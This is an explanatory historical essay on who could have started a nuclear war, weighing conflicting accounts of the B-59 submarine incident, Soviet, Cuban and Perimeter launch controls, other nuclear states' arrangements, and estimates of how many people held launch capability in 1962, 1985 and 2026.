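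Arkhipov described something different in a 1997 talk in Moscow, published in English in *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*. In his account, the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced to recharge. Aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, the raised structure on top of the boat. Just before firing its cannon, one turned on powerful searchlights that blinded the men on the bridge. Savitsky "physically could not give any orders", and by the time he could see again, it was clear that the aircraft was firing past the submarine. Arkhipov did not say what he himself had done, but he suggested that the captain could otherwise have dived by instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at them.

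A later review by the National Security Archive (2022) relies heavily on an interview with Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. Ketov said that Savitsky panicked on the conning tower, called for an urgent dive and ordered the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But Savitsky could not get down the narrow stairway because a signals officer and his equipment were in the way. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

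| Source | Where he was | Where the crisis happened | What Savitsky ordered | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On B-59, below deck | Underwater | The nuclear torpedo made ready | Savitsky calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | On the surface | Nothing, because he was blinded | The aircraft was seen to be firing past the boat |
| Ketov | On another submarine | On the surface | A dive, and the nuclear torpedo made ready | Arkhipov called Savitsky back |

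None of these versions includes a vote, a rule that three officers had to agree, or a formal refusal of consent by Arkhipov. The standing instructions that Arkhipov quoted allowed a captain to use conventional weapons on orders from the head of the Navy or if someone attacked his submarine. That passage doesn't cover who could release the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky may have needed permission from Moscow, or Arkhipov's agreement, or neither. Arkhipov could have influenced Savitsky simply by being a senior officer he trusted.

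Each witness has weaknesses. Arkhipov had the best view, but he was angry about the press reports, which he called part of a plan to destroy the Soviet armed forces, and he wanted to protect the Navy's reputation. The submarine commanders had already left the incident out of their report to Moscow. Orlov was aboard but did not see what happened on the tower, and his account reached print about forty years later. Ketov was not on B-59 and gave his interview in 2012. Savitsky had died by 1997.

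Two other members of B-59's crew, a torpedo unit commander and the head of navigation, also said that Savitsky ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, though neither was on the tower. So he probably gave some such order. It is much less certain whether he meant to fire the torpedo or only to ready it, and whether anyone below began to carry out the order. The Archive calls Orlov's description of it "controversial".

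Even if Savitsky soon changed his mind, the danger extended beyond him. Savranskaya (2005) concluded in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* that poor communications and failing equipment might have led the Soviet captains to consider nuclear weapons more than once during the crisis. The crews knew about events around Cuba mainly from American public radio. "We did not even expect you to come back alive," an admiral told them when they got home.

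### When does another officer make a difference?

Almost everyone on B-59 heard the same explosions and nothing from Moscow, so they had the same reasons to think that war had started. Another officer who sat beside Savitsky in the heat and heard only what he heard might well have agreed with him. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov was useful because he could see the American signals from where he stood. In Orlov's, talking to two colleagues may have given the captain time to calm down, though Orlov says Savitsky had already begun to control himself.

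After 1997, American submarine officers had a better basis for checking an order. Lyman wrote that separate organisations create the sealed authentication values and the combinations for the safe, and send them to the submarines by separate routes. A forger who obtained one would still need the other, so the crew can check an order against two pieces of evidence rather than having several people check the same one. Only the highest command posts have both, and a false order from them could still convince the whole crew.

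The two British officers who authenticate an order provide a similar check, since each uses a separate set of codes. They would be less help to a captain deciding whether to open the prime minister's letter. If the submarine's receivers had failed, no one on board would be getting any signals, and consulting more officers would add no independent evidence about why.

A large crew protects well against a captain who loses his mind, provided that the other officers can tell and are willing to stop him. It protects much less well against a mistake that they all have reason to make. The Navy was right that no captain could have launched alone, but the 150 people aboard a submarine were not independent safeguards, so each crew counts as one group among those who could have started a nuclear war.

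## How did the Soviet Union and the other nuclear states divide control?

Soviet leaders generally gave the people who would fire nuclear weapons less control over them than American leaders did. At first a separate organisation held the warheads. Later, missile crews had armed missiles but could not launch them until Moscow had switched on the command system. The main exception on land was Cuba in October 1962, where General Issa Pliyev had short-range nuclear weapons without coded locks and may for a time have had permission to use them.

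The evidence is poorer than for the United States. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russia's nuclear forces, points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) that almost no Soviet documents on nuclear accidents are available. Historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. They have even less evidence for China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

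### Warheads under separate guard

The Soviet Union stored its first nuclear weapons as components, which only specialised crews could assemble. For about a decade, the industry that made the weapons also stored them and would have delivered them to the troops in a war. Senior political and military leaders apparently had to agree jointly to release one.

In 1958 a new branch of the Ministry of Defence, the 12th Main Directorate, took over this work, and it still handles Russia's warheads. Its units kept the warheads in their own stores. The early long-range missiles stood on duty without warheads, and if an order had come, Directorate troops would have had to bring the warheads out and fit them. The Directorate also held the bombs, and Podvig writes that, by all indications, Soviet bombers took off with nuclear weapons only for tests. In 1960, a Soviet pilot who wanted to drop a nuclear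 bomb without orders would first have had to get one from the Directorate, while some NATO pilots were sitting in aircraft with bombs already attached.

Separate storage could not work at sea. When a ship or submarine sailed with nuclear weapons, its crew took custody of them. This is how B-59 came to carry a nuclear torpedo beyond Moscow's reach.

This arrangement stopped working for land-based missiles in the second half of the 1960s. A missile in a silo could launch quickly only if its warhead was already in place, so the Directorate installed the warhead and handed the armed missile to the crew. A launch order had to contain codes matching those sent out in advance by the General Staff, the high command of the armed forces. These codes only proved that an order was genuine, and devices that physically blocked a weapon, like the American PALs, came much later. So for some years Soviet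 missile crews may have been able to launch without an order, as Minuteman crews were. It is unclear how many officers such a launch would have required or exactly when this period ended.

### What did Pliyev have in Cuba?

The Soviet plan for defending Cuba, which the leadership approved in June 1962, included 80 nuclear warheads for cruise missiles with a range of 111 miles. In September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, added 12 warheads for the Luna, a short-range rocket, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. He turned down another 18 nuclear-armed missiles that the Defence Ministry wanted to send. These figures come from Soviet military records published by the National Security Archive (2013), and a cable from the defence minister, Malinovsky (1962), confirms the total of 98 warheads.

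Malinovsky and Matvei Zakharov, the chief of the General Staff, gave Pliyev his orders. In their *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), signed on 8 September, they told him that the Soviet government would decide whether his forces went into combat. They were less thorough about who would authorize the use of each kind of nuclear weapon.

| Weapon | Warheads sent | Who would order its use, under the signed memorandum |
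|---|---|---|
| R-12 and R-14 missiles, aimed at the United States | 36 and 24 (the 24 never left their ship) | Moscow |
| Cruise missiles | 80 | The General Staff, for a strike on the American base at Guantanamo; otherwise not stated |
| Luna rockets | 12 | Not stated |
| Bombs for Il-28 aircraft | 6 | Not stated |

A second order with the same date, which Malinovsky never signed, would have let commanders in Cuba decide for themselves to use the short-range weapons if the United States attacked and they could not reach Moscow. *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations* (Kramer, 1995) mentions a further condition, that all other means of defence had proved insufficient. The terms were much like those Eisenhower had given his commanders.

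General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, revealed at a conference in Havana in 1992 that the short-range weapons had been in Cuba. He said Malinovsky had given the commanders the same permission orally before they left Moscow, and other Soviet veterans agreed. But according to Kramer, Malinovsky considered the idea and dropped it, so during the crisis Pliyev had no authority to use the weapons or even to take the warheads out of storage.

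Moscow's cables during the crisis don't settle the matter. On 22 October, the day Kennedy announced the discovery of the missiles, Malinovsky told Pliyev to prepare to repel an invasion without the missile division or any nuclear warheads. On 26 October Pliyev reported that he had decided to move warheads closer to the missiles. He asked Moscow to approve this and to let him prepare the short-range missiles for launch if the Americans landed. Moscow refused both requests. The next afternoon, Malinovsky (1962) cabled, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow.

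The National Security Archive treats the ban as indirect support for Gribkov, because Moscow would have had more reason to issue it if commanders thought they already had permission. That is plausible, but governments often repeat standing rules in a crisis, and the word "confirm" suggests that Malinovsky thought he was doing so. Pliyev's request does not show that he had never had the authority. The unsigned order applied only when Moscow was out of reach, and Pliyev was in touch with Moscow, so he would have had to ask even if he had the authority in that order.

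What his troops could physically have done is clearer. Kramer found that no technical safeguard protected any of the nuclear weapons in Cuba. The Archive believes commanders could not have used the R-12 and R-14 missiles without codes from Moscow. Both may be right if those codes only authenticated an order, as Podvig describes for Soviet forces generally at that time. Nobody disputes that the troops had the means to fire the short-range weapons.

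But Pliyev could not have fired them alone. The warheads were stored separately under General Nikolai Beloborodov, and Pliyev would have needed help all along the chain of command. Some of the warheads were still being unloaded from a ship on the nights of 26 to 28 October. Beloborodov wrote in the 1990s that "only madmen could unleash a war" with such weapons, according to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*. He might have refused to release them, although refusing during an American landing would have been harder than condemning their use decades later.

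The Archive concludes that Soviet troops would almost certainly have used the weapons in their first salvo against an invasion. That seems too confident, since after 27 October they would have had to defy a direct order. But that same day, a Soviet unit shot down an American U-2 spy plane, although its rules allowed it to fire only at attacking aircraft. Khrushchev had not wanted this and at first blamed the Cubans. A nuclear attack would have needed more people and preparation than firing one anti-aircraft missile, but the incident shows that officers on the island did not always follow Moscow's rules.

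American planners would not have anticipated the danger. They had photographed the Luna launchers but discounted the possibility that they had nuclear warheads, and they mistook the cruise missiles for conventional coastal defence weapons.

The warheads stayed in Cuba after the crisis had apparently ended. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962), sent around 5 November under code names, Malinovsky told Pliyev to keep them under his command. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy in Havana, proposed training Cuban soldiers to take over all the remaining weapons. He changed his mind as he got to know Fidel Castro, who ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba had tactical nuclear weapons and should keep them. On 22 November Mikoyan told Castro that an unpublished Soviet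 law, which he had probably made up, forbade handing over the weapons. The warheads left on 1 December.

### Why Moscow distrusted delegation

Soviet leaders were worried about losing control of nuclear weapons even before 1962, but Kramer argues that the Cuban missile crisis made them much more determined to keep decisions in Moscow. He calls his conclusions tentative because the most important documents are still in Russian archives.

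Khrushchev had considered putting the Luna rockets and Il-28 aircraft under Castro's command. On 26 October, Castro sent him a message urging a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. Khrushchev did not intend to use nuclear weapons, no matter what happened to the island. If he had handed over the rockets and aircraft, Castro, whose aims were quite different, would have decided whether to use them.

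Pliyev was a more difficult case because he was loyal. Khrushchev and Malinovsky had chosen him partly because he was an old friend of both, but he asked for looser rules at the worst moment of the crisis, when he and his men expected an attack. Kramer thinks officers in such danger naturally tend to overreact, and this also describes the major at Kunsan.

The Soviet Union then applied the same caution to its allies in the Warsaw Pact. Several of them had aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but Soviet troops held every warhead, even though the Pact officially had "joint nuclear forces". In a war, Soviet troops would also have taken command of the allied missiles and aircraft that received the warheads. There were about 16 storage sites in East Germany and three more in Czechoslovakia under a 1965 treaty. An East European officer recalled that nobody from his side could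 enter them, and neither could Soviet officials who did not work there. NATO allies, by contrast, had one of the two keys for some missiles. Several Warsaw Pact governments asked unsuccessfully for a share in the decision to use nuclear weapons.

This policy seems to have kept East European officers off the list of people who could have started a nuclear war. But Soviet planners did not rule out delegating launch authority to their own commanders. Podvig writes that throughout the 1960s they assumed the high command would have time in a crisis to send orders and "if necessary, delegate the authority to launch".

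### A system that Moscow has to switch on

In the late 1960s rival Soviet missile designers disagreed so fiercely about nuclear strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission settled it by recommending that the country plan to absorb an attack and then retaliate. This required orders to get through even after nuclear explosions had destroyed part of the command network. The engineers who designed the new command system also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid, though nobody could have tested whether they succeeded.

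In peacetime the equipment physically cannot carry out a launch order, which is the system's main protection. If the warning network detects an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff sets up a conference call, probably with the country's leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Each of the three has a portable terminal, the Russian "nuclear suitcase". If they agree, they send what Podvig calls a preliminary command, which opens the channels for a launch order but doesn't launch anything. The General Staff then waits for proof of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on the country's territory, before the leaders decide whether to give the launch order.

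Podvig thinks it almost certain that the Soviet leader could not order a launch alone. Wellerstein observes that almost every nuclear state now appears to leave the decision to its head of state. If Podvig is right, the Soviet Union restricted its leader more than the United States restricts its president, and a count of who could have started a nuclear war should include the Soviet leadership as one group of perhaps three people.

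The arrangement also greatly affects how many people lower down could launch a missile. The Russian missile force has almost 6,000 officers on duty at its posts, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*. If the central block works, none of them can launch anything in peacetime, even together. The block seems to have survived the neglect that followed the Soviet collapse. *Strategic Command and Control*, an older page from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that silos and regiments wrongly signalled that they were in "combat mode", but that the main system could prevent an accidental launch.

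Officers' judgement still mattered. In the mid-1970s a fault sent about thirty command centres an order to go on combat alert. All but one division recognised it as a mistake. The order would only have raised that division's readiness, not launched any weapons, but the incident suggests that roughly one command in thirty would act on a false order that the others ignored.

The block also affects whether Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer famous for preventing a nuclear war, counts among the people who could have started one. In September 1983 he was on duty at a satellite centre when its computer reported several American missiles. He judged the alarm false and said so. Petrov could not have launched a missile himself, and his superiors might well have recognised the mistake without him. Podvig argues that they could have sent only the preliminary command on the basis of the alarm. On that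 reading, Petrov could have helped create an occasion for nuclear war but could not have started one.

In 1978, an officer in the Far East ran his radar station's main computer in training mode while showing the station to a visiting party official. He hadn't told his superiors, and the warning of a simulated Chinese missile attack reached the General Staff. The army command called off the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

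### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter in the early 1980s so that its missiles could retaliate even if an attack had killed the leaders. While in flight, Perimeter's command missiles broadcast a launch order directly to the missile silos. According to Ezra Beudot's essay *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, the system went on duty in 1985 with three officers in a deep bunker.

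Three conditions had to hold before the reserve command post could give the order:

- the leaders had already sent the preliminary command;
- nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory;
- the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone.

According to Grunge's *Inside Russia's Doomsday Machine*, a popular article, the retired general Varfolomei Korobushin said in 1992 that a combination of light, radioactivity and a rise in air pressure would have triggered the system. Beudot lists seismic sensors instead of radioactivity. The exact combination is uncertain, but an accident would be unlikely to produce several of these signals at once.

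The nickname "Dead Hand" comes from the belief that Perimeter would then fire without a human decision. Podvig found that Soviet officials did discuss an automatic mode in the 1980s. They would have switched it on only in a period of threat and told the enemy they had done so. The leadership did not give the idea enough support, and the command system has never operated that way. Somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation and decide. Podvig's account is better evidence than the popular ones because it rests on Soviet documents, but how much freedom the officers had once the conditions held is still unknown.

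Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, visited the Perimeter bunkers in the early 1980s. According to a 2012 column in West Hawaii Today, "a handful of duty officers" there might have had to decide whether to retaliate. Yarynich thought it was stupid to keep such a deterrent secret, an objection that applies equally to Eisenhower's instructions.

Perimeter adds people to the count, but very few, and only in extreme circumstances. If the crews worked in four shifts, as the staff of the missile force's central command post do, about a dozen officers would have taken turns, three at a time. They resembled American commanders with predelegated authority, except that they were much more junior and faced much stricter conditions. The American Atlantic commander could infer an attack from silence alone, but the Perimeter officers could launch only if there had also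 been nuclear explosions and the leaders had sent a command beforehand.

An ordinary order went down through armies, divisions and regiments, and an officer at any of these levels could have hesitated or refused. A command missile bypassed them all, so once the three officers in the bunker had decided to launch, hardly anyone could stop them.

On the other hand, Perimeter probably made a mistaken launch by the leaders less likely. A general secretary who expected to die within minutes would have been under pressure to fire based on a radar report. If he knew that others could retaliate after his death, he could wait. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger of leaving the decision to a few junior officers depends mainly on how often false alarms happen compared with real attacks, and there have been many false alarms and no attacks.

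General Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty. Little has become public about its condition since. Since 2020, Russia's published nuclear doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data about a missile launch, before anything explodes. Podvig thinks the basic procedure is probably unchanged, and that Russia may have added the wording mainly to make an attacker less certain.

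### China and India: warheads kept apart, with exceptions

China and India have long relied on storing warheads away from their launchers, as the Soviet Union did in the 1950s, so that a missile crew without a warhead cannot start a nuclear war. In March 2025 the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* estimated that China had about 600 warheads, nearly all of them stored this way. According to Singer's *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who is also the Communist Party leader, can order their use.

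This separation is weakening. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, Chinese missile battalions take turns being ready to launch and hold drills every month. The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China was making progress towards being able to launch after a warning but before the enemy's first warhead explodes. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* adds that China had fired several long-range missiles in quick succession in a test a year earlier. Soldiers could not launch that fast if they first had to fetch the warheads, so more crews would need to have armed missiles on hand.

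Chinese submarines raise the same problem as Soviet ones did. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* describes how a Chinese submarine fired a missile more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific on 6 July 2026. A submarine on patrol is useful as a deterrent only if its warheads are on board. It is not publicly known whether a Chinese crew could launch them without a code from outside.

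India announced in 2003 that only a political council chaired by the prime minister could authorise nuclear use. It had also approved alternative chains of command for retaliation, but has never published who is in them. SIPRI now thinks that India may sometimes keep warheads on missiles in peacetime, and estimates that there are 12 (The Wire, *India deploys 12 nuclear warheads mounted on missiles during peacetime*, 2026). They would be on a single submarine that occasionally patrols (The News, *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, 2026). India has also begun to put land-based missiles in sealed canisters, which are better suited to storing missiles with warheads attached.

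If these estimates are right, India has gone from having almost no crews with armed weapons to having perhaps one. The increase is small by Cold War standards, but it changes the kind of control India has, because an officer at sea whose missile already carries a warhead is restrained only by his colleagues and by locks, if there are any.

### Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

Pakistan faces the always/never dilemma most sharply. In 2011 it tested the Nasr, a missile with a range of about 60 kilometres, built to stop an Indian armoured advance. A missile with that range has to be near the front, where Indian troops might overrun it or cut its communications. That risk is a strong argument for letting the local commander fire it without asking permission.

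Pakistani officials have repeatedly denied that they would delegate this decision. They say that the National Command Authority, a body of ministers and military chiefs under the prime minister, controls every nuclear weapon, and that the weapons have coded locks. Analysts generally believe that Pakistan stores its warheads apart from the missiles in peacetime. All this may be true, but official denials are weak evidence on this subject, as Lyndon Johnson's in 1964 showed. Pakistan's plans for a war, when it would have brought warheads and missiles together, matter more, and they are secret.

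Israel has never officially confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes no rules for their use. Arnan Azaryahu, an aide to a senior minister during the war of October 1973, told the historian Avner Cohen in 2008 that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had asked Prime Minister Golda Meir to allow preparations for a nuclear demonstration. He said she refused. If he remembered correctly after 35 years, even the defence minister needed her permission. But this is only one man's account, and it doesn't show what the people guarding the weapons could have done without her consent.

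North Korea has published more about its rules than Israel or Pakistan. A law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole command of its nuclear forces. It also provides that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. This condition is much looser than Perimeter's, because a conventional strike on a headquarters could meet it even if no nuclear weapon had exploded and Kim were still alive.

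The law doesn't specify who or what would carry out the strike. The most likely arrangement is that certain officers have orders to fire if they believe the command is under attack, which would amount to predelegation. They would have to judge the situation during a bombardment, perhaps without working telephones. Alternatively, the threat may be largely a bluff, meant to discourage South Korea and the United States from trying to kill Kim. A ruler who fears a coup has good reason not to let several officers launch nuclear weapons without him, so fewer people may have real authority than the law implies.

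As artificial intelligence enters military command systems, several governments have promised that a human will always decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France pledged this in 2022. Singer, writing in June 2026, cites an American defence act for the 2025 fiscal year that calls for keeping a human in the loop, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. He thinks leaders would keep the decision for themselves anyway. None of these commitments binds Russia or North Korea, and they leave governments free to use AI in the warnings and advice leaders receive before deciding.

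## How many people could have started a nuclear war?

At any moment in 1962, about a thousand people or small groups could have caused the first nuclear explosion of a war. By 1985 the number was closer to a hundred, and in 2026 it is probably a few dozen. Each figure could easily be three or four times too high or too low, because governments have published how many weapons they had but rarely how many people could have fired one.

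### The count

The estimate covers people on duty at one moment on an ordinary day. Crews worked in shifts, so several times as many people held these positions over a year. The first three classes are counts of individuals, while the fourth is a count of groups that share no members. A weapon counts only if it was ready to fire and the people beside it needed no code or part from elsewhere.

| Class | About 1962 | About 1985 | 2026 |
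|---|---|---|---|
| May order use at any time | 3: American, Soviet and British leaders. High confidence | 5–6: also France, China and probably Israel. High confidence | 9: one for each nuclear state. High confidence |
| May order use if conditions hold | 7–50: top American commanders and some below them. Medium confidence | 8–55: the same, plus an airborne general, three Perimeter officers and a British captain. Low confidence | 0–30: Perimeter officers, a British captain, unknown officers elsewhere. Low confidence |
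| Could fire alone | 20–500: pilots of single-seat aircraft on alert. Low confidence | 0–100: mainly British and carrier pilots. Low confidence | 0–10: no known cases. Medium confidence |
| Groups that could fire together | 500–1,600: bomber, missile, submarine and air-defence crews. Low confidence | 20–260: mainly crews at sea. Medium confidence | 1–30: submarine crews and command posts. Low confidence |
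| Total | 530–2,150 | 33–420 | 10–80 |

Only the figure in the first row has grown. It includes one decision-maker for each state, although some states may require several leaders to agree.

The low figure for commanders with conditional authority comes from Eisenhower, who expected only six or seven commanders to read his instructions. The high figure adds about 40 officers at the level of a numbered army, fleet or air force, the lowest level his 1957 authorisation permitted. The estimate of 40 is a guess, since no released document lists these officers. Lay noted that the 1958 draft would also have let the heads of joint task forces and similar commands hold the authority.

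Like Ellsberg, Blair (2020) reported in *Loose cannons* that launch authority was passed down the ranks. He wrote that every president from Eisenhower to Reagan gave it to senior commanders, who passed it on to admirals and generals, usually of two-star rank. One holder was the general aboard Looking Glass, an aircraft that Strategic Air Command kept in the air around the clock as a reserve headquarters. One of Blair's former superiors, who became deputy head of Strategic Air Command under Reagan, told Blair after retiring that he could have ordered an all-out nuclear attack.

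Blair published no orders to support this testimony, but it fits the 1957 authorisation, and he had interviewed many senior generals. He also wrote that President Clinton and his defense secretary, William Perry, withdrew the authority in about 1993, and that Perry confirmed this. The American part of the 2026 figure is therefore zero.

The number of people who could fire a weapon alone is the least certain figure. If Ellsberg's story is right, Kunsan had ten or twelve such pilots. NATO wanted two armed aircraft ready in each capable squadron, so a hundred squadrons would have provided 200 pilots, though not all of those aircraft were single-seaters. The rest of the upper figure allows for 300 interceptor pilots with nuclear rockets. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) reports that the Navy had assigned 167 nuclear targets to its Atlantic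 carriers, so aircraft carriers could have added many more pilots in a crisis.

Most of the groups in 1962 were bomber crews. *U.S.-USSR Strategic Forces, 1962*, a summary based on the work of the historian Raymond Garthoff and a memoir by McNamara, lists 1,300 US strategic bombers, 156 long-range land-based missiles and 144 missiles on submarines. *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran, 1997) estimates that about 30 per cent of the bombers were on alert for most of the Cold War. At that rate, about 390 crews were on alert in 1962. During the Cuban crisis, an eighth of the bombers, or about 160, were in the air carrying nuclear weapons.

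The land-based missiles add about 50 groups if each crew controlled three missiles. If every missile had its own crew, they add as many as 200, because the force was still growing and reached about that size by the end of the year. At 16 missiles per boat, the submarine missiles filled nine boats, of which about five would have been at sea. The low figure also includes the four Soviet submarines sent to Cuba and 34 American anti-aircraft sites. The high figure allows for 30 Soviet submarines and, as a guess, a thousand air-defence, artillery and short-range missile units.

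The 44 Soviet long-range missiles and 155 heavy bombers add nothing to the count, because a separate organisation held their warheads and bombs.

### How the 1985 figure for groups works

By 1985 American bombers and land-based missiles needed codes from outside, so most of the remaining groups were at sea.

The American submarine figure starts with 41 boats, the size of the Cold War fleet before its oldest boats retired. According to Norris and Cochran, ten of those had left the fleet by the early 1980s, and another left in September 1985. Eight new Trident boats entered service between 1981 and 1986, and six is a reasonable guess for the number in service in 1985, which gives a total of 36. About five would have been in overhaul, and roughly 60 per cent of the remaining 31 were at sea.

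| Group | Calculation | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| American missile submarines | 31 × 60% | 19 | 19 |
| Soviet missile submarines | 60 × up to 20% at sea, and as many ready in port | 0 | 24 |
| British missile submarines | One on patrol | 1 | 1 |
| French missile submarines | Assumed | 0 | 3 |
| American command posts holding codes | Assumed | 0 | 10 |
| Other warships with unlocked weapons | Assumed | 0 | 200 |
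| Total | | 20 | 257 |

The Soviet figure could be zero because the Soviet Union had reportedly fitted electronic locks to its strategic and tactical weapons. The report of these locks comes from *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1986), a Stanford physician's study of the people who worked with the weapons. Nobody outside Russia can say with much confidence how well the locks worked on submarines.

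Most of the range comes from whether warships are counted. Their nuclear weapons had no coded locks either, but sailors would have had to bring a bomb up from the magazine and load it before they could fire it. A strict count leaves these ships out, while a loose one might include a couple of hundred of them.

Command posts are included because, according to Blair's article, the codes needed to send a valid launch order were spread among military headquarters, and Clinton and Perry left them there. A few officers in such a post might have been able to send an order that the crews would accept as genuine. Blair wrote that a launch officer like himself could not have told it from an authorized one. Sending such an order would have been harder to arrange than a launch by a single crew, since other headquarters would see the message, but it could have launched the whole force.

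### Which assumptions matter most?

The total changes most if it includes people who worked with weapons that were not ready to fire. Abrams put the number of people with access to American nuclear weapons in the mid-1980s at about 120,000, nearly 300 times the highest total for 1985. *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, says the official programme for screening these people still covered about 66,500 in 1990. Many were guards, storekeepers and technicians, who might have been able to damage or steal a weapon but could not have fired one without a lot of help.

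Counting group members has a smaller effect. The 19 American submarines in the table count as 95 people if five officers on each had to know that there was no order to launch, and as 570 if the Navy was right that at least 30 had to take part. Abrams reports that others disputed the Navy's claim. Counting everyone aboard gives almost 3,000, but that includes people, such as cooks, who had no say in a launch.

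Counting only documented authority hardly changes the 1962 total of a thousand people. The documents show about seven commanders with conditional authority, and Blair's and Ellsberg's accounts raise that to perhaps 50. Whether an officer had authority matters much more to the nature of the danger, because a commander with authority could give an order and expect others to carry it out, while an officer without it had to deceive or recruit them.

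The size of the stockpile is a poor guide to how many people could have started a nuclear war. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives an American stockpile of 27,305 weapons in 1962 and 22,941 in 1985, a fall of only 16 per cent. The number of strategic weapons on alert rose from about 1,700 in the war plan of 1961 to roughly 7,250 at the end of 1989. Over the same period, locks sharply reduced the number of people who could have used one without a code.

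The number has therefore fallen since the Cold War, though most of the decline came before the Cold War ended. The 1985 estimate assumes a day without a crisis. Abrams expected commanders to hand out the codes for short-range weapons in a crisis. About 8,900 American weapons were outside the active strategic force that year, and if units had received the codes for even a tenth of them, the total could have returned to near its 1962 level.

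Since then the United States has locked away the captain's key on its submarines, and the fleet has shrunk. Captain Michael McHugh, who managed the Navy's submarine security programme until 1998, wrote that the fleet was due to drop to 14 boats. The uncertainty about 2026 comes mostly from other countries. The high estimate of 30 groups includes ten Russian submarines, six Chinese, two French, one British and one Indian, plus ten American command posts. Russian and Chinese crews may need a code from shore, and if they do, the estimate falls by more than half.

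### Would one shot have led to a war?

No one has ever fired a nuclear weapon without authority, so the evidence about whether a war would follow is indirect.

If an officer had fired a single weapon, his government would have had every reason to say so at once and offer proof, and the other side would have had good reasons to listen. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that even if the United States attacked first, it would severely damage only 42 per cent of the Soviet Union's strategic forces, leaving enough to devastate America. A president who knew that could hardly have considered retaliation safe. Kennedy's plan for a conflict over Berlin, which Burr reproduces, also separated "selective nuclear attacks" from "general nuclear war", so his officials thought it at least possible to stop before general war.

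During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a Soviet unit broke its rules by shooting down a U-2 over Cuba. Kennedy did not retaliate, and the crisis ended the next day. This is only a partial precedent, because the missile was not nuclear and killed one man, but Kennedy and Khrushchev did contain an unauthorised attack at the height of the crisis. They might also have contained the use of a nuclear depth charge in the open ocean, or of a nuclear anti-aircraft rocket fired over northern Canada after a false warning of bombers.

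Restraint is much harder to imagine after an explosion on a capital. According to Blair (2014), a review of Eric Schlosser's research on nuclear accidents, American studies concluded that a few Soviet weapons could kill the country's leaders and cut off its forces. An officer who saw Washington destroyed could not have known whether one crew had acted alone or such an attack had begun. Until October 1968, commanders' instructions called for a full nuclear response if the president was dead or missing. Under the 1961 war plan, an attack by the alert force alone would have killed about 80 million people in the Soviet Union.

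Moscow's practice of waiting for a nuclear explosion before retaliating would not necessarily have prevented a war either, since an unauthorised American missile would have caused such an explosion. Soviet leaders might have noticed that only one missile had arrived and asked why. But if they had been expecting war for days and believed more missiles were on the way, they might not have waited for an answer.

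Training also led crews to expect escalation. In October 1973, during a war in the Middle East, Blair's crew in Montana received an emergency message to prepare to fire. The two men took out their keys and waited. They had practised so often that they assumed a launch order would follow and the war would grow into a full nuclear exchange. Their exercises usually included a pause for negotiations, after which the attacks resumed. The order, which was for political leaders to give, never came. Blair's account is good evidence of what crews expected, but weaker evidence of what a president would have done.

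The chance that using a nuclear weapon would start a war depended on the type of weapon and when it was used. A strategic missile fired in October 1962 would have been more likely to bring a nuclear reply than a short-range weapon used in a quiet year, which would probably have caused a severe diplomatic crisis. Nobody can reliably estimate either probability.

The number of groups counted fell by about nine-tenths between 1962 and 1985, but the danger from unauthorised use may have fallen by less. Many of the groups in 1962 were air-defence or artillery units, whose weapons had short ranges and might have exploded over their own side's territory. Those left in 1985 were mostly submarine crews with long-range missiles, and launching these would have started a war immediately.

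### People who could have, but never would have

This count includes everyone who was able to start a nuclear war, whether or not they would have been willing to. Most were trained officers with no wish to use a nuclear weapon unless ordered to, and one could argue that the number who might have used one without orders was close to zero.

The count includes everyone who had the opportunity to start a nuclear war, whatever their intent, so it cannot give the probability of a war by itself, and the thousand people in it should not be treated as equally dangerous. But excluding everyone who seemed unwilling would be a mistake, because armed forces have never been able to tell in advance who would act.

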